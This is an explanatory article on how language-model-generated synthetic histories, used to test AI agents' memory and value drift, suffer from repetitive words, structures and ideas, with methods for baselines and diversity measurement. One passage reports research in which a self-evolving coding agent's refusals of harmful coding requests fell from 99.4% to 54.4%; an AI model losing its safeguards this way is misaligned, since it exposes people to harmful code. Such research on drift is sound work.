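# Diversity collapse and stylistic uniformity in text generated by language models

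## Synthetic histories and the problem of uniform text

A synthetic history is a record of past conversations, tasks or notes that a language model writes and researchers give to an AI agent as if the agent had lived through it. Researchers use it in place of real experience, which would take too long to gather. But language models tend to repeat the same words, plots and moods across documents, which can distort what researchers learn from the agent.

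Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant's values change over six months of daily use. The researcher cannot wait that long, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Instead, a second model, called the generator, writes 180 daily conversations in which an invented user plans meals, argues with a landlord and struggles with a spreadsheet. The assistant under test, called the subject agent, reads them all, and the researcher asks it the same moral questions before and after. If the answers change, real use might have had the same effect. The change might instead come from patterns in the generated text, since anyone who reads ten of the conversations in a row may notice that the user is always polite and the last message always solves the problem.

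Researchers already build such histories to test memory. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes three ten-day histories, each containing 12 facts about the user that should change how an assistant helps. For example, one user only has about 15 minutes at a time, so an assistant that has learned this will split work into short parts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the facts and the conversations that convey them, and it was also the subject agent. The histories in *DolphinBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, are much longer, with at least 500,000 tokens of user messages each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its generator writes only the user's side, and each agent supplies its own replies because no two agents would answer alike. Much of the finished history is therefore the subject agent's own prose, with any stylistic habits it has.

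### How the generator produces text

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men", 3% on "students", and smaller shares on thousands of other tokens. Software draws one token, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

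Software that always picks the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text, and the same text every time from the same prompt. If it instead draws tokens strictly in proportion to the model's probabilities, there are so many unlikely tokens that one is drawn often enough to disrupt the text. Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing a token to get a result between these extremes.

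*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a language model as a tree. Every partial text is a branching point, every complete text is the end of a path, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. This helps explain how a set of conversations can be monotonous even when each one reads well. If the researcher uses the same prompt for every conversation, the software starts from the same point in the tree each time and carries nothing over from the last run. If the branches about a looming work deadline hold 20% of the probability, about 36 of the 180 conversations will feature one. None of the 36 contains a mistake on its own, but together they are unrealistic as one user's history because a real user's deadline would pass.

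The probabilities come from training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which a model learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum threads. This yields a base model, which only continues text. Given half a forum argument, it produces more of the argument. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers adjust its weights (the internal numbers that determine the probabilities) on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. The model's output can lose variety at this stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) locates the loss in the weights.

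### Two routes into the subject agent

One way to give the subject agent a history is conditioning, which means putting the history in the agent's context or memory store without changing its weights. The context is all the text the model can use when it computes the next token, and it has a maximum size. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, could handle 400,000 tokens, too few for a *DolphinBench* history. An agent with a history that long needs a memory store, usually a set of notes that it writes and rereads. In *Can an LLM dream?*, the agent reads its whole memory at the start of each day, and each night it adds, updates or merges items based on the day's transcript. Such an agent therefore answers questions about its values from its own summary of the history. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, warn that repeated summarizing can distort facts ("semantic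 drift") and that agents can entrench poor ways of working ("procedural drift"). Either kind of drift could plausibly change an agent's value score even if its values stayed the same.

The other route is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the history and changes its weights. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, and on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. On immigration, one small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 with WildChat and by 0.01 with Alpaca, which instead raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The two sets differ in subject matter as well as origin, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of synthetic text. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat produced more neutrality because its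 replies came from GPT-3.5, a model prone to neutral, refusal-style answers. If they are right, training on GPT-3.5's style of answering shifted the Llama model's measured position on immigration.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested both routes with experience that the agents had generated themselves. A coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and distilled strategies from them. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when those strategies were in its context. Models that trained on their own generated data also became less safe in every case the researchers tested. The drop in the coding agent's refusals is striking because the tasks were so innocent. But it is unclear from the two percentages alone whether the agent had come to care less about harm or whether the advice on getting code written made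 code a more likely continuation.

### Value drift and apparent drift

Because of that ambiguity, it helps to distinguish value drift from apparent drift. Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent favours or refuses, caused by its experience. Apparent drift is any measured change in value scores, whatever its cause. Tests measure apparent drift, and further argument is needed to show that it is value drift. (Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" more loosely, for any shift in the values a model expresses over the course of training.) Conditioning leaves the weights unchanged, so in that case the agent is the model together with its memory store, and a change is lasting if it carries over into new sessions through the notes.

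Researchers usually score a model's values by asking it the same questions before and after adding context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares p(y | x, ∅), the probability of answer y to question x with an empty context, with p(y | x, c), the probability of the same answer given accumulated text c. The models debated moral dilemmas or read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, then answered the original questions again. Ten rounds of debate produced a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs. Reading, which is closer to what happens with a synthetic history, produced smaller shifts, from 6.7% for the least affected model to 27.2% for Grok 4.

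Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a stance, and scored their choices. The models' actions and statements did not always change together. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted by 13.0% in what it stated and by 25.6% in what it did, so a study using only a questionnaire would have missed about half of the change. On conservative material, longer reading generally produced larger shifts, so two histories of different lengths can't be compared fairly even if they describe the same events.

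Open-ended answers need another step, because someone has to decide what stance an answer takes. Bhatia and colleagues put together 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then assigned each answer a probability of supporting, being neutral towards or opposing the position at issue. Averaging over a topic gives three numbers, and the drift magnitude for a stance is a subtraction:

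M(stance) = v_after(stance) − v_before(stance)

If the neutral share rose from 0.40 to 0.78, the magnitude would be 0.38. This figure includes any effect of the history's wording as well as its events, and doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) illustrates how much wording and framing can affect a model's choices. Eight models read a narrated history of moral or immoral conduct and then faced a fixed decision. The probability of the moral choice changed by 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points, depending on the model. When the same history was attributed to a different named actor, the effect shrank in four models, as one would expect if it depended on the history being the agent's "own". Yet in three models the other actor's history still shifted the choice. That shift is apparent drift, and it is hard to attribute to anything the agent had experienced.

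### Three kinds of sameness

Homogeneity is how much more the texts in a collection resemble one another than the texts in a stated comparison set do. Researchers often measure resemblance with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands, that represents a text as a point in space, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

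Uniformity can occur within a single text as well as across texts. For example, an assistant may open every reply in a conversation with the same compliment. One cause is conservative sampling, which favors high-probability tokens.

Uniformity can also appear across texts from one generator, as with the 36 looming deadlines. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) calls this intra-model repetition. It can also come from the people who build histories, who often impose a template. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which every synthetic session has an opening phase, an exploration phase, a phase that conveys the fact to remember, and a closing phase. This structure suits a memory test, whose builders need to know exactly where each fact went in, but it is an odd way to portray six months of someone's life. *SMMBench* (2026), another memory benchmark,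 varies the length of replies from turn to turn so that the invented speakers don't all settle into one tone and rhythm.

Texts from different generators can resemble one another, which Jiang and colleagues call inter-model homogeneity. Its strength is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. In value experiments, the resemblance may extend to the values expressed. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports simulated conversations among personas whose starting values came from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. On the stricter criterion, only 1.9% of personas drifted between their first two conversations and the full record with GPT-4o, and 6.4% with a small Gemma model. But the simulated population as a whole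 had moved away from the intended mix of values towards what the survey calls survival values (security ahead of self-expression). The shift was in the same direction whichever model was used, so replacing one of these models with another would not have removed it.

The remedy therefore depends on which kind of sameness a history has. Different sampling settings may fix a repetitive conversation, and adding a second generator may break up patterns specific to the first, though it helps little with patterns the two share. The literature often calls all of these problems "mode collapse", a term that Rios-Sialer finds is used loosely for a wide range of phenomena. Diversity collapse is more specific. It means that a generator's output concentrates on a few common forms or ideas, and rarer ones appear too seldom.

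### Why this is not model collapse

Model collapse is a different problem, though it sounds similar. It is the decay that occurs when developers train each new model on data generated by the previous one. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this cycle as alternating steps of fitting and sampling. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, gives an example from machine translation, where systems tend to produce the masculine French *président* rather than *présidente*, and where the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared under repeated training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which no round of training includes real data and the model's output shrinks to a single outcome.

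In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, all of which concern a loop between models and data. They contrast the more catastrophic predictions with the diversity collapse that they say is "happening now". The conversations in a synthetic history can be too alike without such a loop, as when one generator, trained once, writes all 180 of them. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites earlier work that found a single model's output is less diverse than its training data even before any retraining.

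Developers can avoid model collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it, but this does not add variety to a history that a generator has already written. Feeding a fixed model its own output is not model collapse either. Generators often read their own earlier conversations to keep names and dates consistent, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the variety of sentences may even increase when a fixed model repeatedly processes its own text. A true loop appears only if the subject agent trains on the history and then writes the next one.

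### Two risks and an order of work

False drift occurs when the uniformity of a history changes the subject agent's value scores, even though the events in it would not have done so. Hidden drift occurs when real experience would have changed the agent's values, but the scores stay flat because the uniform history lacks the rare or varied events that would have caused the change.

Anyone producing or judging a synthetic history should first choose what to compare it with, because a similarity score can't be interpreted without other text for comparison. They should then measure the similarity. If they then adjust the generator, its settings or its prompts, they should measure again to see whether the change worked. Finally, they should test the subject agent for artefacts, using control histories that share the original's style but leave out the events.

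## Choosing a fair comparison

Suppose the 180 conversations in the earlier example have a mean pairwise similarity of 0.8. This score is the cosine between two texts' embeddings, averaged over every possible pair:

S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Here z is a text's embedding and n is the number of texts, so 180 conversations give 16,110 pairs. A score of 0.8, on a scale that ends at 1, doesn't by itself show collapse, because two conversations about late rent will share a language, a topic and much of their vocabulary however inventive the writer is. To interpret the score, a researcher needs a null baseline, which is the similarity expected without collapse.

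The score also depends on the embedding model. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, ran the same human answers through two embedding models. The average similarity was 0.657 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 0.727 with BGE-M3, so no fixed threshold can separate varied answers from uniform ones.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known study of homogeneity across models is by Jiang and colleagues, published in October 2025. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot queries, such as "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Name one meaning of life". They had more than 70 models answer each prompt 50 times and embedded the answers with text-embedding-3-small. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to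 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

Jiang and colleagues found that pairs of answers to different prompts had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.8 looks very high by comparison. For each prompt, they also pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. Those 50 came from about eight models on average. If each model's answers had resembled only one another, all 50 would have come from one model.

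The study won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Announcing the award, the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, suggests that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique answers. Asking people the same question is the natural comparison, but the study did not include it.

### A stricter baseline

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the study using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. They first reproduced the reference value, finding a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts. One such pair consists of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any writer's answers to a single prompt will exceed this baseline if they stay on topic, so exceeding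 it is not evidence of collapse.

They instead compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and they kept pairs from different groups. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read the answers and assigned each one a single core idea. The median similarity was 0.723 for pairs found by the first method and 0.703 for pairs found by the second. Similarity exceeded 0.8, the study's threshold for convergence, in 32% of pairs from the first method and 20% from the second, so two answers can pass the threshold while expressing distinct ideas.

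Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a real effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p sampling, a setting meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share among different-idea pairs. However, the 61.2% describes pairs from a single model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of many models. Within that pool, 28% to 44% of all same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8, only about 1.4 times the different-idea share. The evidence that a single model repeats itself therefore looks stronger than the evidence that all models converge.

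The stricter baseline has two faults, which bias it in opposite directions. People answering the same question sometimes have the same idea, so a baseline made only of different ideas is too low and can make ordinary agreement look like collapse. But models wrote all the answers, and if they share a way of phrasing things, even different ideas will look more similar, which raises the baseline and hides some of the homogeneity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to similarity when topics differ. Pairs of answers by one model on unrelated prompts scored 0.111, against 0.109 for pairs by different models. They concede that answers written by people are needed to tell whether style matters within a topic.

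The floor also varies widely by prompt. With the clustering method, the typical similarity of different-idea pairs ran from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. This range is unsurprising, since the prompts include both "Write 3 to 4 lines about India" and a request for another way to say "Fingers crossed". Similarity is also only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. Given one same-idea pair and one different-idea pair, the same-idea pair has the higher cosine similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

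Some evidence suggests that narrow prompts are not the main cause. If they were, prompts that leave more room should produce much more varied answers. Jiang and colleagues had three people estimate how many reasonable answers each of a sample of prompts allowed. Across 42 models, average similarity was 0.800 for prompts that at least one person thought allowed more than 20 answers, and 0.837 for the rest. That difference is small, although relying on one rater out of three is a fairly crude way to sort prompts.

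The count of eight models also needs a baseline. If the 50 most similar answers were drawn at random from the 1,250, each of the 25 models would have about a 0.125 chance of being absent, so the expected number of models would be 25 × 0.875, or about 21.9. The observed count of eight falls between 1, which would indicate complete separation between models, and 21.9, which would indicate complete mixing. Schaeffer and colleagues call 21.9 a rough guide, since the most similar answers are not a random draw. Nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 truly varied writers answering the same prompt.

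### Time as a river

The Hivemind study's most vivid example is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues instead had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compares time to. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river and the rest formed a long tail that included sculptors, pickpockets, weavers, fires and trains, with 37 comparisons in all.

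The two-cluster description was wrong, but the models' answers still varied little. Many of the rarer comparisons come from a few models that offered the user several metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appear only in such lists. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of comparisons, meaning the number of equally common kinds that would give the same diversity, was just 1.86.

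For a synthetic history, the distribution of similarity between days matters as much as the average. A collection in which most days follow one plot and a few are quite different can have the same mean similarity as one in which every day differs slightly from the one before, but only the first contains rare events.

Time was also a convenient choice of topic because it had the highest similarity within a model, 0.854, of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Food had the lowest, at 0.741. The October 2026 revision of the Hivemind paper has a more careful caption, which mentions only "two visually prominent regions" and states that the reference is not a matched baseline. The body still refers to two primary visual clusters.

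### What people write on the same prompts

Even if 90% of a model's metaphors for time were rivers, this would not prove collapse, because the model may be accurately reflecting human habit. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus. Identical answers from two models also prove little without a human comparison, since people who complete the phrase "as busy as a ..." often give the same answer.

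Davey and colleagues have since added a human comparison, though on different prompts. They picked 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They had 23 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) answer every prompt 50 times. Using the same embedding model as the Hivemind study, they measured an average similarity of 0.857 between one model's repeated answers, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

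The fairest of these comparisons is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. The larger gap of 0.200 comes from comparing one model with several people, since researchers can't erase a person's memory and ask again. Davey and colleagues defend that comparison by noting that many people consult the same model. That is reasonable for studying a model's influence on culture, but for a synthetic history, it matters more whether the history portrays one person or many.

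Length could have explained the result, since the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to its first 500 characters and measured again with BGE-M3 embeddings. The gap between one model and several people fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. The cut is crude, because it often compares the opening of a model's answer with a complete human one, but the small change makes length an unlikely explanation. The gap also appeared in all 13 languages when they counted shared four-character strings instead of using embeddings.

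Low similarity is not always a good sign, because it can come from broken output. In their data, 245 of the 253 pairs of different models were more alike than the human answers were. The eight exceptions all involved at least one of two very small models that often produced gibberish outside English.

Other comparisons with humans also find that models' answers are less varied. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. They found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 writers for metaphors about four experiences, such as a boring class or a messy room. They also had models play the same writers,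 based on the writers' real backgrounds, and answer in the same fixed format. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, and with the default settings the best model reached 75.3% of the diversity of people writing without AI.

Dong and Yakura's similarity scores are very different from those in the Hivemind study. The human pools without AI averaged about 0.4, and the best simulation that wrote partly in the writers' native languages scored 0.528. Dong and Yakura used a different embedding model and compared each metaphor with the average of all the others, so a score of 0.528 in their study may show more collapse than 0.75 in another.

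The direction of the gap in diversity between people and models is thus fairly well supported, at least for short answers and creative tasks, but its size is much less certain. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) applied several measures to the same ideas from people and from GPT-4o. The standardized gap was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large when measured by embedding similarity across the whole pool of ideas as when measured by categories of ideas.

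### Why clean human text is scarce

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot with three prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left the data out of their comparison.

Their experience is common. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect data online. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers, 44 had seen text they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that newer researchers miss some of it. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, so neither figure reliably shows how common it is. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill in part of it.

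AI help tends to make different people's writing more alike, so contamination of this kind makes the human baseline too uniform and the models look better than they should. Davey and colleagues do not discuss AI help among their limitations. If some of the OpenAssistant2 volunteers used a chatbot, the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

Cleaning the data can introduce the opposite error. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI text, 31.8% treated high similarity between workers' answers as a sign of it. That is sensible for many purposes but circular in a study of homogeneity. People do sometimes write the same thing, and deleting their answers for being alike produces an artificially varied human baseline. Automatic detectors are not reliable enough to settle which answers a model wrote, and they work especially badly on text that a person and a model wrote together. Velutharambath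 and colleagues recommend reporting results both before and after filtering, which would at least expose this problem.

It is better to know where the text came from. Dong and Yakura had their survey page detect when a writer switched to another tab or window. The first switch brought a warning and the second ended the session, which happened 24 times in the group working without AI. A writer could still use a phone. Supervised writing sessions are safer but cost more and yield less text. Text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, avoids most of the problem, but its topics and style may be out of date. More recent web text isn't a clean substitute, since models wrote some of it.

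### Building the comparison for a synthetic history

None of these studies measured anything like six months of one person's conversations, so a researcher has to adapt their methods. The two speakers need separate comparisons. In real use, a person writes the user's messages and a model writes the replies, so human text is the right comparison only for the user's side. The natural comparison for the assistant's side is real replies from that assistant. If the history portrays one user, the ideal human text also comes from one person over a similar period. People repeat themselves, so a baseline drawn from 180 strangers would make any consistent character look collapsed.

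Matching by prompt, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline, suits a study in which everyone answers the same question, but it can mislead when a generator writes one user's whole history. The generator may receive the same instruction for all 180 conversations, even though the user it portrays would bring a different problem on most days. If the researcher used a same-prompt floor of 0.7 for the whole history, 180 conversations about meal planning could pass as normal. To avoid this, the researcher can check whether conversations on the same task, such as two arguments with a landlord, are more alike than two real ones, and whether the subjects across the whole history vary as much as those in a real user's log.

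The comparison texts should also match the generated texts in length, register (the kind of language a situation calls for) and period. Asking the generator for messages of human length is better than trimming its output afterward. Typed requests to a chatbot are often short and careless, so essays or forum posts would be a poor reference for them. Period matters because seasons and news give real conversations shared topics, and because later text is more likely to contain AI writing. If no source meets all these conditions, a small set of texts known to be written by humans is better than a large set of doubtful ones, and the researcher can state which conditions the small set fails to meet.

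The choice of which text to embed can also change the result. When AI wrote only the explanations in Dong and Yakura's experiment, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those of people working alone. But the same pool was clearly more uniform when the measurement included the explanations. For a chat history, it makes sense to score the user's messages and the full transcripts separately.

There will usually be fewer human texts than synthetic ones. This doesn't bias mean pairwise similarity, though a smaller sample makes the average noisier. Measures that pool all the text, such as the share of distinct phrases, fall as the collection grows, so the difference in size alone can make the synthetic text look less diverse. Davey and colleagues averaged within each prompt before comparing, so that 50 answers to one question did not count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Repeating the measurement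 with a second embedding model is an easy further check, and reading a sample helps confirm that low similarity reflects variety and not broken text.

The final report should give the floor, the observed value and the human value together. The published figures for text-embedding-3-small are an example. The two studies used different prompts, so exact comparisons are valid only between rows from the same study.

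| Pairs of texts | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers to different prompts | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Models' answers to one prompt, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different people's answers to one prompt | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Different models' answers to one prompt | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| One model's repeated answers to one prompt | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

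If the landlord conversations in a synthetic history score 0.80 and real ones from a comparable user score 0.78, there is little to fix. If the real ones score 0.60, the generator is probably repeating itself, and the next step is to check whether the repetition is in the words, the structure or the events. Without a score for real conversations, the researcher can still report how far the synthetic score is above the floor, but can't tell how much of that difference would also appear in a real user's conversations.

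## Measuring repeated words, structures and ideas

Two conversations about late rent can share a phrase such as "I completely understand your frustration", a sentence pattern, an opening compliment, or a plot in which the landlord gives in after one polite letter. No single measure covers all of these similarities, and they need different remedies. For example, telling the generator to avoid the phrase won't change the plot.

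Almost every measure also changes with the length of the text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares nine diversity scores on news articles and their summaries. The full articles (452 words on average) scored as less diverse than the 52-word human summaries on all nine, although people wrote both. Researchers therefore often cut texts to the same length before scoring them. *SPA* (2026), a paper on synthetic training text, drops every text under 100 words and cuts the rest to 100. For a conversation, keeping only the first 100 words would lose the ending, so it is better to take equal blocks from the beginning, middle and end.

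### Repeated words

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The tenant called and the landlord called back" has eight words, six of them distinct, so its ratio is 0.75. The ratio falls as a text grows, because every writer keeps reusing words like "the". The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) removes most of this effect with a window of fixed size, say 50 words, that slides through the text one word at a time:

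MATTR = average of (distinct words in the window ÷ words in the window), over all windows

A text shorter than the window has no valid score. A word that recurs only every 200 words has no effect on the result.

MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity", is roughly the number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. The software reads from the first word, updating the type-token ratio as it goes. Each time the ratio falls to 0.72, it counts one segment and resets the ratio. MTLD is the number of words divided by the number of segments (with a fraction for an unfinished segment at the end), averaged over a forward and a backward pass. A text of 600 words with eight segments in each pass scores 75. Length affects MTLD less than it affects the plain ratio, but the score is unstable for short texts. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu,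 Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves it undefined below 50 words. Many real messages to a chatbot are shorter than that, so a researcher would have to join all of a user's messages in a session before scoring them.

Neither MATTR nor MTLD can detect repetition from one text to the next. If a generator wrote the same conversation 180 times, both scores would be about as high as for a single copy. They may reveal little even about single texts. MATTR was one of only two scores in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* that showed no difference between human and model summaries.

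Comparing each word's frequency with its frequency in human writing is more informative. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the first 500 or so words of thousands of human texts and had them write the next 500 in the same style. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate. It used "tapestry" in 23% of its outputs, although the texts ranged from podcast transcripts to academic papers.

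Those results are now dated, and the list of words does not carry over to other models. Even in that study, both assistant versions of Llama 3 over-used "unease" more than any other word. Researchers should therefore build a new list from the generator's own output and matched human text. The list should record how many documents contain each word as well as how often it occurs. One Llama base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single document repeated the name 308 times.

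### Repeated phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. N-gram diversity extends the type-token ratio to short phrases, with all the texts joined together:

NGD = Σ (distinct n-grams ÷ all n-grams), for n = 1 to 4

This measure reaches its maximum of 4 when no word or phrase occurs twice. Unlike MATTR, it detects phrases that recur across conversations. It does not detect paraphrases, and the score falls steeply as the collection grows.

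*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared two collections of about eight million words each, one written by humans and one by a variety of models. The human texts used 122,758 distinct words, and the models' texts used 46,260. In the human collection, 89% of four-word phrases were distinct, compared with 69% in the models' collection. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, against 870 times in the human texts. Massaro matched the collections by size but not by topic, so the human texts may have been more varied partly because they covered a wider range of subjects.

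Massaro's figures also show that n-gram diversity can be misleading when texts differ in length. His four ratios add up to 1.81 for the human collection, which has eight million words, and 1.33 for the models' collection. *The Inner Life of an AI*, a 2022 memoir that ChatGPT wrote, scores 1.80 even though it repeats "as an AI" 110 times. It scores that high only because it is short, at about 31,000 words. An excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, a human memoir, scores 2.73.

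Self-repetition is a more direct test for stock phrases. For each four-word phrase in a text, the researcher counts how many other texts contain it (Nᵢ), adds up the counts and takes a logarithm:

SR = log(Σ Nᵢ + 1)

The score for a collection is the average over its texts. Suppose one conversation shares the phrase "let me know if" with 60 other conversations and "one step at a" with 39 others, and shares no other phrases. Its score is log(100), or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. A phrase with one word changed does not count as a match. Longer texts score higher because they contain more phrases that might recur.

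This length effect can reverse a comparison. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts, first freely and then with a word limit based on the length of the human answer. Without the limit, Llama-3.3-70B had a self-repetition score of 1.89, far above the human answers' 0.55. With the limit, its score fell to 0.52, slightly below the human score.

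Compression offers a quick overall check. The program gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more:

CR = size of the original text ÷ size of the compressed text

A higher compression ratio means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that the ratio correlated strongly with most of the other scores, so it can stand in for several slower ones. Like them, it rises with text length.

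Some researchers invert the fraction, putting the compressed size on top, so a higher value means less repetition. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text this way, or about 1.85 and 1.70 in the form above. The machine text was therefore less repetitive, the opposite of what most comparisons find. But the ratios describe individual samples, so they can't show whether the machine reused phrases across samples.

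Joining the texts before compressing them lets the program detect repetition between them, but only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,500 words of English. If each of 180 conversations runs to several thousand words, the program misses most of the repetition between them. Joining short blocks of equal length, or only the openings, largely avoids this problem.

### Repeated sentence patterns

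A part-of-speech tag labels a word by its grammatical role. "A romantic comedy" and "the angry landlord" are both tagged as determiner, adjective, noun. Replacing every word in a text with its tag and compressing the result measures repeated grammar, regardless of vocabulary. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, this score detected more differences between human and model summaries than any other.

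This measure also depends on length, though less completely than self-repetition does. In the experiment by Kambhatla and colleagues, Llama's answers scored 5.73 without the word limit and 5.16 with it, while the human answers scored 4.91. The limit therefore removed about 70% of the gap.

The compression score doesn't reveal which patterns recur. To find them, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, searched for syntactic templates. A template is a sequence of tags that occurs at least a set number of times in a collection. In practice, they tagged every text and kept the 100 most common sequences of a given length, from four to eight tags. One seven-tag template matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a". They then computed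 two scores:

template rate = texts with at least one template ÷ all texts

templates per token = average templates per text ÷ average words per text

On film reviews, 95% of the models' summaries contained a six-tag template, compared with 38% of the human texts. Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so the second score corrects for length by counting templates per word. On that score, GPT-4o's summaries (0.041) were close to the human ones (0.040), while Llama-3-70B's were much higher (0.151). On reviews of medical evidence, which are formulaic even when people write them, GPT-4o used fewer templates per word than the human authors did (0.011 against 0.049). Newer models have replaced all of these, so the method is now more useful than the specific results.

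Where templates come from affects how easily a researcher could remove them. Shaib and colleagues compared the output of OLMo, a model with public training data, with the most common tag sequences in a sample of that data. About 75% of the templates in OLMo's output were among these common sequences, compared with 34% of the other sequences in its output. So the model had learned most of its templates before anyone trained it to be an assistant.

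Other grammatical habits seem to come from post-training. Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in the texts from their continuation experiment. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, ...") at 5.3 times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to the human rates than the assistant versions were.

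These habits also differ between models. A classifier using only the 66 features identified which of six models or a human had written a text 66% of the time, against 14% by chance. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters even though the models were imitating particular people. A history generated by one model is therefore likely to have that model's grammar throughout, whoever the user is meant to be.

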